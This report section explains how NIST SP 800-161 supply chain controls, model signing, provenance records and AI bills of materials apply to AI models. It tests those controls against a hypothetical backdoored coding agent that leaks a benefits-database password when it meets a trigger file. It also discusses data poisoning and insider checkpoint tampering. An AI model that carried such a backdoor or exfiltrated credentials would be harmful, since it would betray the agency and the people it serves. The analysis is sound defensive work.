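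The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, part of the 2018 law that Boyens mentioned, requires agencies to report on the progress and effectiveness of their supply chain risk management. It also set up the Federal Acquisition Security Council to coordinate the work across government, because agencies might otherwise impose conflicting requirements on the same suppliers.

SP 800-161 doesn't apply to national security systems, which include classified networks, unless the officials responsible for those systems approve it. It therefore won't automatically cover the frontier models that the Pentagon plans to put on its secret and top secret networks.

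Organisations outside government can use the guidance voluntarily. A supplier to an agency is bound by the terms of its contract. Boyens and colleagues warn agencies against a general clause requiring compliance with SP 800-161. They want the buyer to choose the requirements that fit the product, but they supply no ready-made contract language. An agency that wants to require a vendor to announce any replacement of the base model inside a product has to write that clause itself.

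For cloud services, agencies should first apply the security rules of FedRAMP, the government's programme for assessing cloud providers, and then use SP 800-161 for anything those rules don't cover. This would normally apply to a hosted AI model.

### Three levels of an organisation

Boyens and colleagues divide supply chain risk management among three levels. They don't discuss AI, so the questions in the last column below are illustrations of what each level might have to decide about a model.

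| Level | People involved | Main documents | Example question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enterprise | Agency head, chief information officer and other senior leaders | Overall strategy, policy and high-level implementation plan | Will the agency use models whose supplier is under foreign control? |
| 2. Mission and business process | Programme managers, purchasing and engineering managers | Strategy, policy and implementation plan for one area of work | Which tasks may an AI agent do without human review? |
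| 3. Operational | System owners, contracting officers, engineers and testers | A C-SCRM plan for each system | Which version of which model is in this system, and who supplied it? |

Senior leaders' decisions limit what the lower levels may do, and leaders should revise those decisions in response to reports from below. The head of the organisation remains ultimately accountable but can delegate day-to-day work. Large agencies may also want a central office that assesses suppliers for the whole agency, so that several programmes don't each investigate the same company.

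A central view could matter a lot for AI. Suppose three offices buy a contract-review tool, a coding assistant and a search tool from different vendors, all built on the same base model. Each office's plan would list a different supplier. Somebody would have to compare the plans to see that one backdoor could affect all three tools, and the comparison would work only if each vendor disclosed its base model. NIST SP 800-161 recommends researching how concentrated a market is, partly to find shared dependencies like this one.

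The guidance also covers technology that enters an agency without a purchase. Boyens and colleagues note that open-source software can bypass the usual checks, and they recommend policies for both it and goods bought on a government charge card. The same reasoning applies when an employee downloads an open-weight model. No contracting officer is involved, so the agency may not have a chance to review the model until people have started using it.

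### The plan for each system

A specific AI model would appear in the operational plan. Boyens and colleagues expect this plan to describe the system, its architecture, the agreements with suppliers, the key staff, the contingency plan and the safeguards in place. They want staff to consult and update it regularly, and warn against writing one just to satisfy an auditor.

NIST released separate instructions for such plans on 30 June 2026. *Developing Security, Privacy, and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Plans for Systems* (Licata, McWhite and colleagues, 2026), also known as SP 800-18 Revision 2, replaces the 2006 version. It covers three connected plans for each system, one each for security, privacy and supply chain risk. According to NIST's *Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Risk Management Plans*, the guide links the contents of these plans to the steps of the Risk Management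 Framework, the process federal agencies use to choose safeguards for a system and authorise it to operate.

NIST's *Open for Public Comment*, the notice for the 2025 draft, describes the plans as collecting information about what an agency protects within an authorisation boundary and in connected systems. The boundary contains all the components that an official approves as one system. If an agency runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the weights are inside the boundary with the rest of the software. A hosted model with its own authorisation is outside the boundary, and the plan has to treat it as a connection to somebody else's system.

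### The cycle of framing, assessing, responding and monitoring

Every level repeats the same four steps.

- **Frame:** leaders set out their assumptions, their limits on money and staff, and how much risk they will tolerate.
- **Assess:** staff identify threats and weaknesses, then estimate how likely harm is and how bad it would be.
- **Respond:** the organisation accepts the risk, avoids it, reduces it, or shares or transfers it.
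- **Monitor:** staff check whether the response works and watch for changes in the system, the supplier or the wider world.

Likelihood here means the probability that a threat exploits a weakness within a given period. NIST SP 800-161 bases the estimate on past frequency for accidents such as floods, and on the adversary's capability and intent for deliberate attacks. This distinction is useful for backdoors because no case has been confirmed in government, so an estimate based on past frequency would be about zero. The experiments already provide good evidence of capability. Intent is harder to judge and may depend on intelligence that most purchasing staff never see.

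An appendix to SP 800-161 provides a risk exposure framework with a sample template and six scenarios. The scenarios cover foreign control of suppliers, counterfeit telecommunications equipment, industrial espionage, inserted malicious code, unintentional compromise, and reused components with vulnerabilities. The malicious code scenario most closely resembles a planted backdoor.

A hypothetical agency that wants a coding agent can illustrate the steps. A software company offers one built on another developer's base model, and the threat is that this developer planted a backdoor in the model. The agency's weakness is that it plans to let the agent change live software without review. If the backdoor activates, the agent could insert a security hole into a system that pays benefits, so the impact would be high. The likelihood is uncertain because the agency knows little about the base model's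 developer.

The agency could avoid this risk by choosing a product with a different base model, though that model has risks of its own. It could reduce the possible harm by reviewing every change and keeping payment credentials away from the agent. Contract terms or insurance could shift some of the cost of an incident to someone else, but they wouldn't prevent the benefits system from failing. If the agency accepts the remaining risk, an official should make that decision knowingly and record it.

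Putting numbers on such a case is difficult. Boyens and colleagues recommend probabilistic methods, including Bayesian analysis, for organisations with mature programmes. The simplest version would be

expected yearly loss = P(backdoor) × P(activation within a year, if there is one) × cost of an incident

Suppose an incident would cost $20 million and a backdoor, if present, had a 50 per cent chance of activating within a year. If 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the expected loss is $10,000 a year. If 1 in 50 does, it is $200,000. A safeguard that costs $50,000 a year and halves the loss would be worth buying only in the second case, and nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Safeguards that also prevent more common problems are easier to justify. Code review catches ordinary mistakes as well as sabotage, so an agency may be able to justify paying for it without knowing precisely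 how common backdoors are.

Monitoring has a similar difficulty. NIST SP 800-161 acknowledges that years may pass before anyone exploits or discovers a supply chain weakness, and that it can be hard to tell whether the weakness caused a particular incident. A year with no known incidents is therefore poor evidence that the original assessment was right.

### Foundational, sustaining and enhancing practices

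Boyens and colleagues sort their recommended practices into three groups, in the order they suggest organisations adopt them. Their summary lists 17 foundational practices, 12 sustaining ones and four enhancing ones.

Foundational practices, which create a working programme, include getting support from senior leaders, setting up a dedicated team, deciding which suppliers and products matter most, adding supply chain requirements to purchasing policy and having a process for handling incidents. An agency without these practices may not know which of its products contain an AI model.

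Sustaining practices make the programme more rigorous. The organisation visits important suppliers or obtains independent assessments of them, reassesses them at set intervals, writes requirements into contracts and includes suppliers in its emergency planning. Enhancing practices come last, when the organisation automates routine work, uses quantitative risk analysis, tries to predict changes in risk and works with others to improve the practices.

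This order of priority is general, and NIST SP 800-161 gives no detailed route from one stage to the next. It suggests measuring progress with the four tiers of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide to managing cybersecurity risk. An organisation in Tier 1 doesn't understand its exposure to supply chain risks, while one in Tier 4 exchanges information with its partners in near real time and uses it to act before an incident. The tiers describe how well an organisation manages its suppliers and shares information, so a high tier isn't evidence that its AI models are free of backdoors.

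NIST SP 800-161 advises agencies to set aside dedicated funds for managing supply chain risk. It cautions that stricter demands can raise prices or cause suppliers to stop bidding, sometimes because they fear for their intellectual property. This could easily happen with AI developers, many of whom treat their training data as a trade secret. The guidance therefore links the openness an agency demands to how critical the supplier is. On that principle, an agency could reasonably demand more from the developer of an agent that handles payments than from the developer of a tool that summarises public reports.

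### Controls taken from SP 800-53

Most of the safeguards in SP 800-161 come from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls. A control is a numbered safeguard, and the catalogue groups controls into 20 families, such as access control (AC) and incident response (IR). Some controls have enhancements, which are numbered additions to the basic safeguard.

Boyens and colleagues call their list an enhanced overlay of this catalogue. They selected the controls that directly concern supply chains, explained how each applies to suppliers and marked the levels where it belongs. They also filled gaps by adding two controls, on supplier inventories and on monitoring maintenance, and two enhancements, on counterintelligence training and on software bills of materials for open-source projects.

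For example, AC-5 (separation of duties) is meant to stop one person from controlling every step of a sensitive process. The overlay suggests that, for software, developers shouldn't be able to move their own code into the live system. For AU-6, which covers reviewing audit records, the overlay gives the example of a software update with an invalid digital signature. The update's arrival is a supply chain event and the invalid signature is a security event. Someone who sees both records together has a much better chance of recognising a tampered update.

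To choose controls for a system, an agency first rates the damage a security failure could cause as low, moderate or high. Each rating has a standard baseline of controls, and the agency can add, remove or adapt controls to fit its own risks. It should record the reasons for its choices and have them approved. For many controls, the guidance advises agencies to require the main contractor to apply them and pass the requirement on to its subcontractors. If the contractor simply downloaded an open-weight model, the requirement may not reach the model's developer, who may have no contract with anyone involved.

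The supply chain risk management (SR) family of controls deals most directly with suppliers. The first 12 controls below come from SP 800-53, and SR-13 is one of the controls added in SP 800-161.

| Control | What an organisation has to do |
|---|---|
| SR-1 Policy and procedures | Write a supply chain risk policy and keep it up to date |
| SR-2 Supply chain risk management plan | Plan how to manage supply chain risks to its systems |
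| SR-3 Supply chain controls and processes | Find and correct weaknesses in the way it obtains and handles products |
| SR-4 Provenance | Record where systems, components and their data came from and what happened to them |
| SR-5 Acquisition strategies, tools and methods | Use contracts and buying methods that reduce risk |
| SR-6 Supplier assessments and reviews | Examine the risks that suppliers and their products bring |
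| SR-7 Supply chain operations security | Protect information about its purchases that could help an attacker |
| SR-8 Notification agreements | Agree when suppliers must report a compromise or share assessment results |
| SR-9 Tamper resistance and detection | Make tampering difficult and easier to notice |
| SR-10 Inspection of systems or components | Inspect products for signs of tampering |
| SR-11 Component authenticity | Detect counterfeit components, keep them out and report them |
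| SR-12 Component disposal | Dispose of components, documents and data securely |
| SR-13 Supplier inventory | Keep an accurate list of its suppliers |

Several of these are mainly about paperwork, but they can affect how quickly an agency responds to an attack. If a researcher announces that a popular base model has a backdoor, an agency with good supplier and component records could find the affected systems in hours, while one without them would have to ask every vendor.

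### Checking a supplier before buying

Purchasing staff need to know about a supplier before they can apply these controls. NIST SP 800-161 places most of this research before the contract, when the agency studies the market, sends questionnaires to possible suppliers and builds a risk profile of each. Relevant facts include foreign ownership or influence, past security incidents, financial stability, the origin of components and whether the agency could buy from someone else. In December 2025 NIST issued a fillable version of the publication's questionnaire to help staff collect information for an assessment.

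Fully investigating every supplier would be too expensive, so agencies also need to know how much checking is enough. On 8 July 2026, NIST released SP 1326, a quick-start guide to due diligence based on SP 800-161. NIST describes it as a ready-to-use approach to doing the minimum amount of reasonable research. NIST had invited public comments on a draft from October to December 2024.

Due diligence is mainly useful against case (c), the dishonest supplier. It may uncover a hidden owner or a history of deception, and either would be a reason to choose another supplier. In case (b), an honest developer with good finances and a clean record can pass every check and still have trained its model on poisoned web pages. Due diligence findings can also help an agency decide how seriously to take a backdoor scanner's alarm.

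Boyens and colleagues warn against treating the first check of a supplier as exhaustive. They want contracts to require regular confirmation that the supplier still meets its security obligations, and to let the agency withdraw if the risk grows beyond what it can manage. They also advise against choosing the cheapest technically acceptable bid for information technology. An agency can confirm that a supplier does what it promised through certificates, site visits, independent assessments or the supplier's own declaration, with stricter methods for more critical products.

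### AI in the text of SP 800-161

The three main chapters of SP 800-161 and its controls on access, staff training and audit records never mention artificial intelligence, machine learning or training data. In these sections, "training" means teaching employees about supply chain risks.

In one example from Boyens and colleagues, the supplier of a security chip hides a backdoor in it for a later attack, perhaps on behalf of a foreign government. This resembles case (c) because somebody deliberately built the backdoor into a component. Boyens and colleagues also name Trojans as a type of malware that an inspection might reveal. None of their introductory examples involves a developer whose product learned harmful behaviour from material that strangers had published.

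Despite the omission, the guidance still applies to AI models because it covers information technology products and services of every kind. An agency can treat a model as a component and its developer as a supplier. The people who produce the training data are much harder to fit in. Boyens and colleagues describe what to expect from suppliers, developers, system integrators and service providers, all of whom an agency can question directly or reach through a chain of contracts. Someone who edits an encyclopedia page or comments on a blog is none of these, and has no contract with anyone who later uses the text.

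## Signatures, provenance records and bills of materials for models

An agency can ask each supplier to pass on records with its product, though it can't question the people who wrote a model's training data. NIST's controls on provenance (SR-4) and component authenticity (SR-11) call for such records. The records can expose some tampering and help an agency find affected systems later, but they can't show that a model has no backdoor.

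### What a hash and a signature establish

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same value, and changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash.

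Matching hashes therefore show that two files are identical, but not who made them. A digital signature adds the publisher's identity:

1. The developer computes the hash of the model.
2. The developer signs the hash with a private key that nobody else has.
3. The buyer computes the hash of its own copy.
4. The buyer uses the developer's public key to check that the signature fits this hash.

If the signature check succeeds, the buyer has exactly the bytes that the holder of the private key signed. The buyer still has to know that the key belongs to the developer and trust that nobody has stolen it.

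None of these steps involves running the model, so they don't show how it behaves. An honest developer who trained on poisoned pages will produce a valid signature, and so will a supplier who planted a backdoor. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group with contributors from Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, states that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

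In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, the attackers added malicious code while SolarWinds was building its software, and the company then signed the result with its own certificate. The paper cites the attack as an example of what can happen when a signing key leaks, but it is a better example of what a signature can't prevent, because customers who checked the signature would have found it genuine.

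### Signing a model made of many files

A released model often consists of several weight files, a configuration file and a tokeniser, which splits text into tokens. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, introduced a common way to sign them all together. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The software keeps the signature in a separate file, so the method works for any model format.

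The buyer's software checks the signature on the manifest, hashes each file again and compares the results with the hashes in the manifest. If the manifest includes the chat template and any Python code, the check will also detect changes to those. It doesn't cover files that aren't in the manifest, so the Coalition for Secure AI suggests that repositories could reject uploads with extra files.

A publisher can sign models with a key it keeps for years, but anyone who steals the key can then sign malicious models. With Sigstore, an open-source signing service, the publisher has no long-lived key to steal. It logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that expires within minutes, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. Someone who takes over the account could still sign in the publisher's name, but the publisher can watch the log for signatures it didn't make.

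A contract that requires a "signed" model achieves little unless it also specifies the signer's identity. In the commands shown in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking a model enters the signer's claimed identity and the login provider that vouches for it. The impostor account that spread PoisonGPT could have signed its files under its own name, and the check would have succeeded for anyone who entered that name. OMS also accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can create in any name.

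According to the Coalition for Secure AI, signing "completely" eliminates the risk that a malicious distributor alters a model, but this is true only if the buyer checks the signature against the right identity. The buyer should also repeat the check just before loading the model, as the coalition recommends, because someone could change the file on the buyer's server after the download.

### Attestations about training

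A build attestation is a signed statement about how a file was produced. The best-known scheme for ordinary software is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Its records list the hash of the finished file, the platform that built it, the instructions used and the inputs. SLSA's lowest level requires only that the record exists. At the highest build level, developers who use the platform can't forge the record.

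For a model, the inputs would be the datasets, the training code and any base model. The timing of the statement also matters, because an insider could alter a model after training but before publication, and a signature made at publication would cover the altered version. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends one attestation when training ends and another at publication. If the two hashes differ and nobody recorded a reason, the developer knows that someone changed the file in between.

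A sceptic can often repeat the build of ordinary software and compare the result with the supplier's file. Hardly anyone could repeat the training of a leading model, and even a faithful repeat would probably give slightly different weights, because processors don't always carry out calculations in the same order. So the buyer has to trust whoever recorded the training. In case (c), the dishonest supplier may control the training platform and can sign a false account of the training. A record from an independent cloud provider would be better evidence, but the provider might know only which files the training run read, not whether they contained poisoned data.

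Attestations could be more useful for the compressed models that volunteers post online, which buyers can't verify with the original developer's checksum. A volunteer could sign a statement giving the original model's hash and the compression method. Compression takes far less computation than training, so a cautious buyer could repeat it and compare the results.

### Hashes for training data

Recorded hashes are a good defence against split-view poisoning, in which an attacker replaces an image after a dataset's publisher has listed the image's address. The publisher records each image's hash when compiling the list. Anyone who later downloads the dataset hashes each image again and discards those that don't match. An attacker who has bought an expired domain can return any image from it, but can't make a different image with the same SHA-256 hash.

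This defence also discards harmless images that websites have resized, because their hashes no longer match, and the loss grows as the list ages. Downloaders also need to get the hashes from a trustworthy source, since an attacker who could edit the published list could replace the hashes along with the addresses.

Checking a hash can't detect content that was poisoned before the publisher recorded the hash. If an attacker plants a malicious comment on a page before a crawler copies it, or edits a Wikipedia article just before a snapshot, the publisher records the hash of the poisoned text. Every later copy will then pass the check, and all users will receive the same poisoned text.

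### Bills of materials for AI systems

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, datasets and software in a system. The two main formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, added AI sections in 2023 and 2024 respectively. The table shows some of the information each can hold.

| Subject | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Task, architecture, inputs and outputs, performance, limitations | Type of model, training information, performance measures, limitations, safety risk |
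| Datasets | Contents, sensitivity, owners and others responsible for the data | Collection method, preparation, size, known bias, how updates arrive |
| Base model | A "pedigree" section that lists a component's ancestors | A link that marks one model as the descendant of another |
| Link from model to data | A list of datasets in the model's description | Separate links for "trained on" and "tested on" |

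Both formats can also hold hashes, so a supplier can identify the exact version of a component. But most of the AI fields are optional, and a supplier could deliver a valid file without filling in the fields for datasets and base models. An agency therefore has to specify in its contract which AI fields the supplier must complete. It should also name the version of the format, because the international standard for SPDX that the Coalition for Secure AI cites, ISO/IEC 5962:2021, predates the AI fields.

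### The Coalition for Secure AI's proposals

The Coalition for Secure AI approved its paper on model signing in September 2025, and OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced its publication that November. The paper describes three levels of maturity. At the first level, a developer signs the finished files. At the second, signatures link each model to the components it came from, including other models. At the third, signed records describe the training process and the model's properties, and the buyer's software automatically checks them against the buyer's rules. A rule might block any model trained on an unapproved dataset.

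In an earlier paper, approved in June 2025, the Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) sets out what developers should record and protect during training:

- For each dataset, the developer would record the exact version, the origin, hashes, the number of tokens and every change made during preparation.
- The developer would protect the record of its mixture weights, which set how heavily training draws on each source. In the paper's example, 80 per cent comes from high-confidence sources, 15 per cent from trusted news and 5 per cent from forums.
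- The developer would sign each checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and verify it before resuming from it.
- Two people would review any code that defines the model's architecture.
- Tamper-proof records of test procedures and results would make it harder to get a malicious model approved with faked scores.

Buyers, for their part, would refuse to deploy models without proper provenance records.

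These measures would mainly protect an honest developer against its own insiders. For instance, an insider who raised the share of forum posts in the training mixture could make the model train on poisoned posts more often without altering any document. The dataset's hashes would still match, but a protected record of the mixture could expose the change. Signed checkpoints address another attack the paper describes, in which an insider alters a recent checkpoint and then forces training to restart from it.

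The Coalition for Secure AI ranks data provenance among the most effective defences against data poisoning. It seems less effective than that against poisoned web pages, because an accurate record would show that a poisoned encyclopedia article came from Wikipedia, a source most developers trust. The coalition also recommends the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, but that recommendation isn't independent, since Mihai Maruseac of Google edited the coalition's signing paper and chairs OpenSSF's model signing project.

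### How widely developers use these records

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to the Coalition for Secure AI. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the signing format NVIDIA uses, reports that Google's Kaggle platform is adopting it too. It is unclear what share of all available models are signed, and NVIDIA's practice is weak evidence of how common signing is on Hugging Face, where volunteers upload many of the files.

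Even when a model is signed, the signature may cover only its files. When OpenSSF introduced the signing format, Maruseac and colleagues listed training data sources, model version and hardware among the details they hoped to add later.

Few leading commercial developers publish their training data. The best-known groups that do are non-profits, such as the Allen Institute for AI, which published Dolma 3, and EleutherAI, which trained its Pythia models on a public dataset. Anyone can search these datasets for a suspicious document. For most commercial models, including many whose weights are public, only the developer can search the training data.

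### Composer 2 and its undisclosed base model

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes AI programming tools, released a coding model called Composer 2. Its launch post, *Composer 2*, attributed the improvement over earlier versions to Cursor's first "continued pretraining run", meaning further pretraining of an existing model. The original post didn't mention that the existing model was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

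VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer intercepted requests to the service and saw Kimi's name in the model's internal identifier. Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Kimi's own employees. Willison (2026) quotes a 20 March statement from Moonshot that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation for Composer 2 and that Cursor used it through Fireworks AI under an authorised commercial partnership.

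Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, admitted that leaving Kimi out of the launch post was a mistake, and the company then published more detail. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, as the base model. Cursor chose it after testing how well candidates predicted the company's own code, how much they knew about coding and how well they kept track of changing information, and also considered how efficiently they ran. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2*, a short summary on Cursor's website, also names the base model.

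Cursor disclosed Composer 2.5's Kimi base when it released the model in May, as Chowdhry (2026) reported in *Cursor*. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* still lists the additional pretraining and fine-tuning data as undisclosed, so customers do not know what data Cursor added.

An agency that bought Composer 2 at launch would have recorded an American supplier, with no sign that a Chinese company had trained the base model. If the agency had banned Chinese models, it could have broken its own rule without knowing. It would also have had no reason to connect later findings about Kimi K2.5, such as Booz Allen's code tests, with a product it was using. Nothing in this episode suggests that Kimi K2.5 has a backdoor or that Cursor broke the model's licence. Zhan and colleagues cite Composer 2 only as an example of an agent that starts from another party's model.

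Cursor trained the model much further. According to The Decoder, Cursor executive Lee Robinson said only about a quarter of the pretraining came from the base. Training on that scale might weaken an inherited backdoor more than the small fine-tuning runs in published experiments did, but those experiments can't show whether it would remove the backdoor.

A signature wouldn't have revealed the base model, because Cursor could legitimately have signed Composer 2 as its own release. Customers who use it as a hosted service also have no weights to check. A bill of materials would have revealed the base model only if Cursor had filled in the field for the model's ancestor. The discovery depended on an oversight by Cursor, which had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and soon blocked it for Composer 2 too.

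### Recall once a component turns out to be bad

A bill of materials for a model is useful mainly when somebody later discovers that a component is bad. It doesn't make the model any safer on the day an agency installs it, and a dishonest supplier can falsify it.

If a base model turns out to have a backdoor, an agency can search its bills of materials for that model's name and hash. If the records are complete, the search will also find products whose vendors fine-tuned the model and sold it under another name. The agency could then start by suspending the AI agents that have access to files or payments. The Coalition for Secure AI points to GUAC, a tool that combines such records so staff can search them together.

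The search fails if any supplier in the chain has left out its base model. If each supplier discloses it with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(agency can trace the product back n steps) = p^n

With p = 0.8 and three steps, the chance is about 51 per cent. An agency may therefore gain more by requiring every vendor to identify the original base model than by collecting more detail about the vendor.

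Recalling poisoned data is harder. If investigators identify 250 poisoned pages, a developer that kept a hash of every training page can quickly check whether it trained on them. The check could miss near-identical copies, because changing a single character changes the hash. Deleting the pages from the dataset does not change the trained weights, so the developer would still have to repair or retrain the model and tell its customers.

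Even a false record can be useful if the supplier signed it, because the signature ties the claim to the supplier and could help the agency end the contract or recover its costs. The Coalition for Secure AI relies on this principle. Buyers decide whose claims to trust, and trust a source less when one of its claims proves false.

A backdoored model can't be recalled until someone finds the backdoor, but an agency can use the same records to trace malware in a model file, a flaw in the software that loads the file, or a supplier that the government has just banned. These problems are discovered more often than learned backdoors, and they alone may justify the cost of keeping the records.

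## The SP 800-161 controls tested against a backdoored model

Suppose an agency buys a coding agent to maintain the website where people apply for benefits. The vendor, an American software company, built the agent by downloading an open-weight model from another company and fine-tuning it. The agent runs on the agency's own servers, where it opens code repositories, edits files and runs tests.

The model has a backdoor that survived the vendor's fine-tuning, as several did in experiments. When the agent opens a repository that contains the trigger, it finds the password for the benefits database, sends it to an outside server and then finishes its work as normal. Nobody at the agency has to type anything unusual. *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes backdoored open-weight coding models that respond to file names and contents an agent comes across while listing, reading or searching files.

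In case (a), somebody altered the model on the public repository before the vendor downloaded it. In case (b), the model's developer was honest but trained it on poisoned data. In case (c), the developer planted the backdoor without the vendor's knowledge. The table gives a verdict on whether each control would expose the backdoor if the agency and the vendor applied it properly.

| Control | (a) Altered later | (b) Poisoned data | (c) Planted by developer | Evidence that would expose the backdoor |
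|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR-6 Supplier assessment | Unlikely | No | Suspicion at most | Independent test results |
| SR-4 Provenance | Yes, if the vendor kept the original hash | Unlikely | No | A hash that differs from the developer's, or a dataset known to be poisoned |
| SR-5 Acquisition methods | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Tests and records that the contract secures |
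| SR-8 Notification | If the developer notices | If the developer finds out | No | A warning from the developer |
| SR-9 Tamper detection | Yes | No | No | A broken seal or signature |
| SR-10 Inspection | Yes | Unlikely | Unlikely | A changed file, or a reconstructed trigger that works |
| SR-11 Authenticity | Yes, if the publisher was an impostor | No | No | A publisher who isn't the developer |
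| SA-11 Developer testing | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | A test that includes the trigger |
| SI-7 Integrity checks | Yes | No | No | A hash or signature that doesn't match |
| RA-5 Vulnerability scanning | After a public report | After a public report | After a public report | A published warning that names the model |

The SR controls below are quoted from FedRAMP's *Supply Chain Risk Management (SR)*, which reproduces NIST's catalogue as of May 2026. The advice on applying them to suppliers comes from Boyens and colleagues.

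### Assessing the companies

Under SR-6, the agency has to review "the supply chain-related risks associated with suppliers or contractors". Boyens and colleagues recommend using the same core factors for every supplier, so that the agency can compare suppliers with each other and over time. They also recommend that the agency record where its information came from.

In this purchase the agency could easily assess the wrong company, because its contract is with the vendor but the backdoor is in the developer's model. The supplier inventory in SR-13 only has to cover "tier one suppliers", those the agency deals with directly, so the developer may not appear in it. The guidance on SR-3(3), an enhancement about subcontractors, partly fills this gap by recommending research on a supplier's own suppliers, down to the fourth and fifth party.

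If that research uncovers a hidden owner, the agency has a reason to pay for closer testing but still no evidence of a backdoor. The honest developer in case (b) would pass. The most useful part of SR-6 here is enhancement SR-6(1), which lets the agency call for testing by a third party independent of the company under suspicion. Those testers would have as much difficulty finding a rare trigger as anyone else.

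SR-5 covers the "acquisition strategies, contract tools, and procurement methods" an agency uses to reduce supply chain risk. NIST leaves the agency to choose them, so whether the control works against a backdoor depends on what the agency writes into the contract. For the coding agent, a useful contract would require the vendor to name the base model and give its hash, keep an untouched copy of the file it downloaded, and allow an independent scan before the agency accepts the product. The enhancement SR-5(2) calls for an assessment "prior to selection, acceptance, modification, or update". The contract should therefore also stop the vendor from replacing the model without warning, because the old test results would not apply to the new model.

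The agency could also skip all of this. The guidance by Boyens and colleagues on SA-4, the control on the acquisition process, allows an organisation to accept off-the-shelf products without verification if it has authorised this, for example through a list of approved products. That may be reasonable for a spreadsheet program, but an agency would be unwise to use the exemption for software that can open its password files.

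SR-8 calls for agreements on the "notification of supply chain compromises". Boyens and colleagues want suppliers to have such agreements with their own suppliers too. These agreements probably stop short of the base model's developer, since a company that posts free weights usually has no agreement with the people who download them. The agency can ask the vendor to watch the developer's public announcements instead. This would help if an honest developer discovered that someone had tampered with its repository or poisoned its data, but a developer who planted the backdoor would have no reason to announce it.

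If the vendor sold the agent as a cloud service, the agency would normally start from FedRAMP's requirements, which FedRAMP sorts into classes. In its list for this family, SR-6 applies in Classes C and D, SR-9 applies only in Class D, and SR-4, which covers provenance, isn't marked for Class B, C or D. An agency that relied only on a FedRAMP authorisation could therefore receive no record of which base model the service uses.

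### Checking the files

SI-7 is about keeping systems free of "unanticipated changes", and Boyens and colleagues list "digital signature or checksum verification" among the tools. This works well in case (a), but in this purchase the agency can't do the decisive check itself because fine-tuning changed the weights. Its copy wouldn't match the developer's published hash even if nobody had tampered with anything.

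Only the vendor had the original download, so the agency should ask the vendor for that file's hash and compare it with the value the developer published. If the two differ, the vendor built its product on an altered model. If the vendor kept neither the file nor its hash, nobody can make this comparison, because downloading the model again would only show what is in the repository today. The agency also needs to verify the vendor's signature on the finished product, in case somebody altered it in transit.

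In cases (b) and (c), both checks succeed. The vendor downloaded exactly what the developer released, and the backdoor was in it.

SR-9 requires a "tamper protection program". *SR*, an online copy of NIST's notes on this control, lists modification and substitution among the threats and covers both distribution and later use. A model on the agency's server needs this protection as much as one in transit, because someone who can write to the server could replace a sound model with a backdoored one. But if the backdoor came from the developer's own training, nobody has modified or substituted the model, and a tamper check would correctly show that it is unchanged since release.

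SR-11 requires the agency to have the means to "detect and prevent counterfeit components from entering the system". The closest equivalent of a counterfeit chip is a model from an impostor's account, such as PoisonGPT. Boyens and colleagues suggest buying from lists of qualified bidders or manufacturers, and a vendor could likewise download models only from accounts whose owners it has confirmed. This control wouldn't catch a thief who had taken over the developer's real account, and it doesn't apply to cases (b) and (c), where the model is authentic.

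SR-4 has a broader scope than the other file controls because it covers "systems, system components, and associated data". An agency could reasonably decide that a model's training data is associated data and ask for its history. In case (b), that history would expose the backdoor only if somebody had already identified one of the listed datasets as poisoned. In case (c), the developer writes the history and could leave out anything that would reveal the backdoor.

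An enhancement called pedigree, SR-4(4), sounds more promising because it involves validating a product's "internal composition", but this is hard to apply to a model. An analyst can check that ordinary software contains the libraries its supplier listed, but there is no established way to examine a model's weights and confirm which documents it was trained on. SP 800-161 itself warns against treating software bills of materials as a replacement for supplier assessments and vulnerability management, calling the lists "complementary, not substitutive".

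### Testing the agent

For an off-the-shelf product, Boyens and colleagues interpret SA-11 modestly, saying the buyer should do some research or "request proof" that the supplier has tested it. An honest vendor could supply extensive, genuine test results and still have missed the backdoor. When Fogel and colleagues gave their backdoored coding assistant a task without the trigger, it built a complete web application in each of five trials, and they found nothing unusual in any of the generated files.

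The agency is more likely to detect a backdoor if it tests the agent on copies of its own repositories, with realistic but worthless passwords in them. If the trigger occurs naturally in the agency's code, such a test may include it, whereas the vendor's demonstration projects probably won't. Even when the trigger is present, the backdoor may not activate. One of Zhan and colleagues' coding agents still had a 7 per cent attack success rate after fine-tuning. At that rate, the agency would need 42 independent encounters with the trigger for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the backdoor activate.

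SI-7 also allows for running code in a contained environment before use. NIST covers this in a separate control, SC-44, on detonation chambers, which are isolated environments for opening suspicious files and programs. According to NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, they are meant to identify malicious code quickly, not for long-term observation. This suits malware in a model file, which acts as soon as a computer loads the file, but not a backdoor that may stay inactive for months until a particular file name triggers it.

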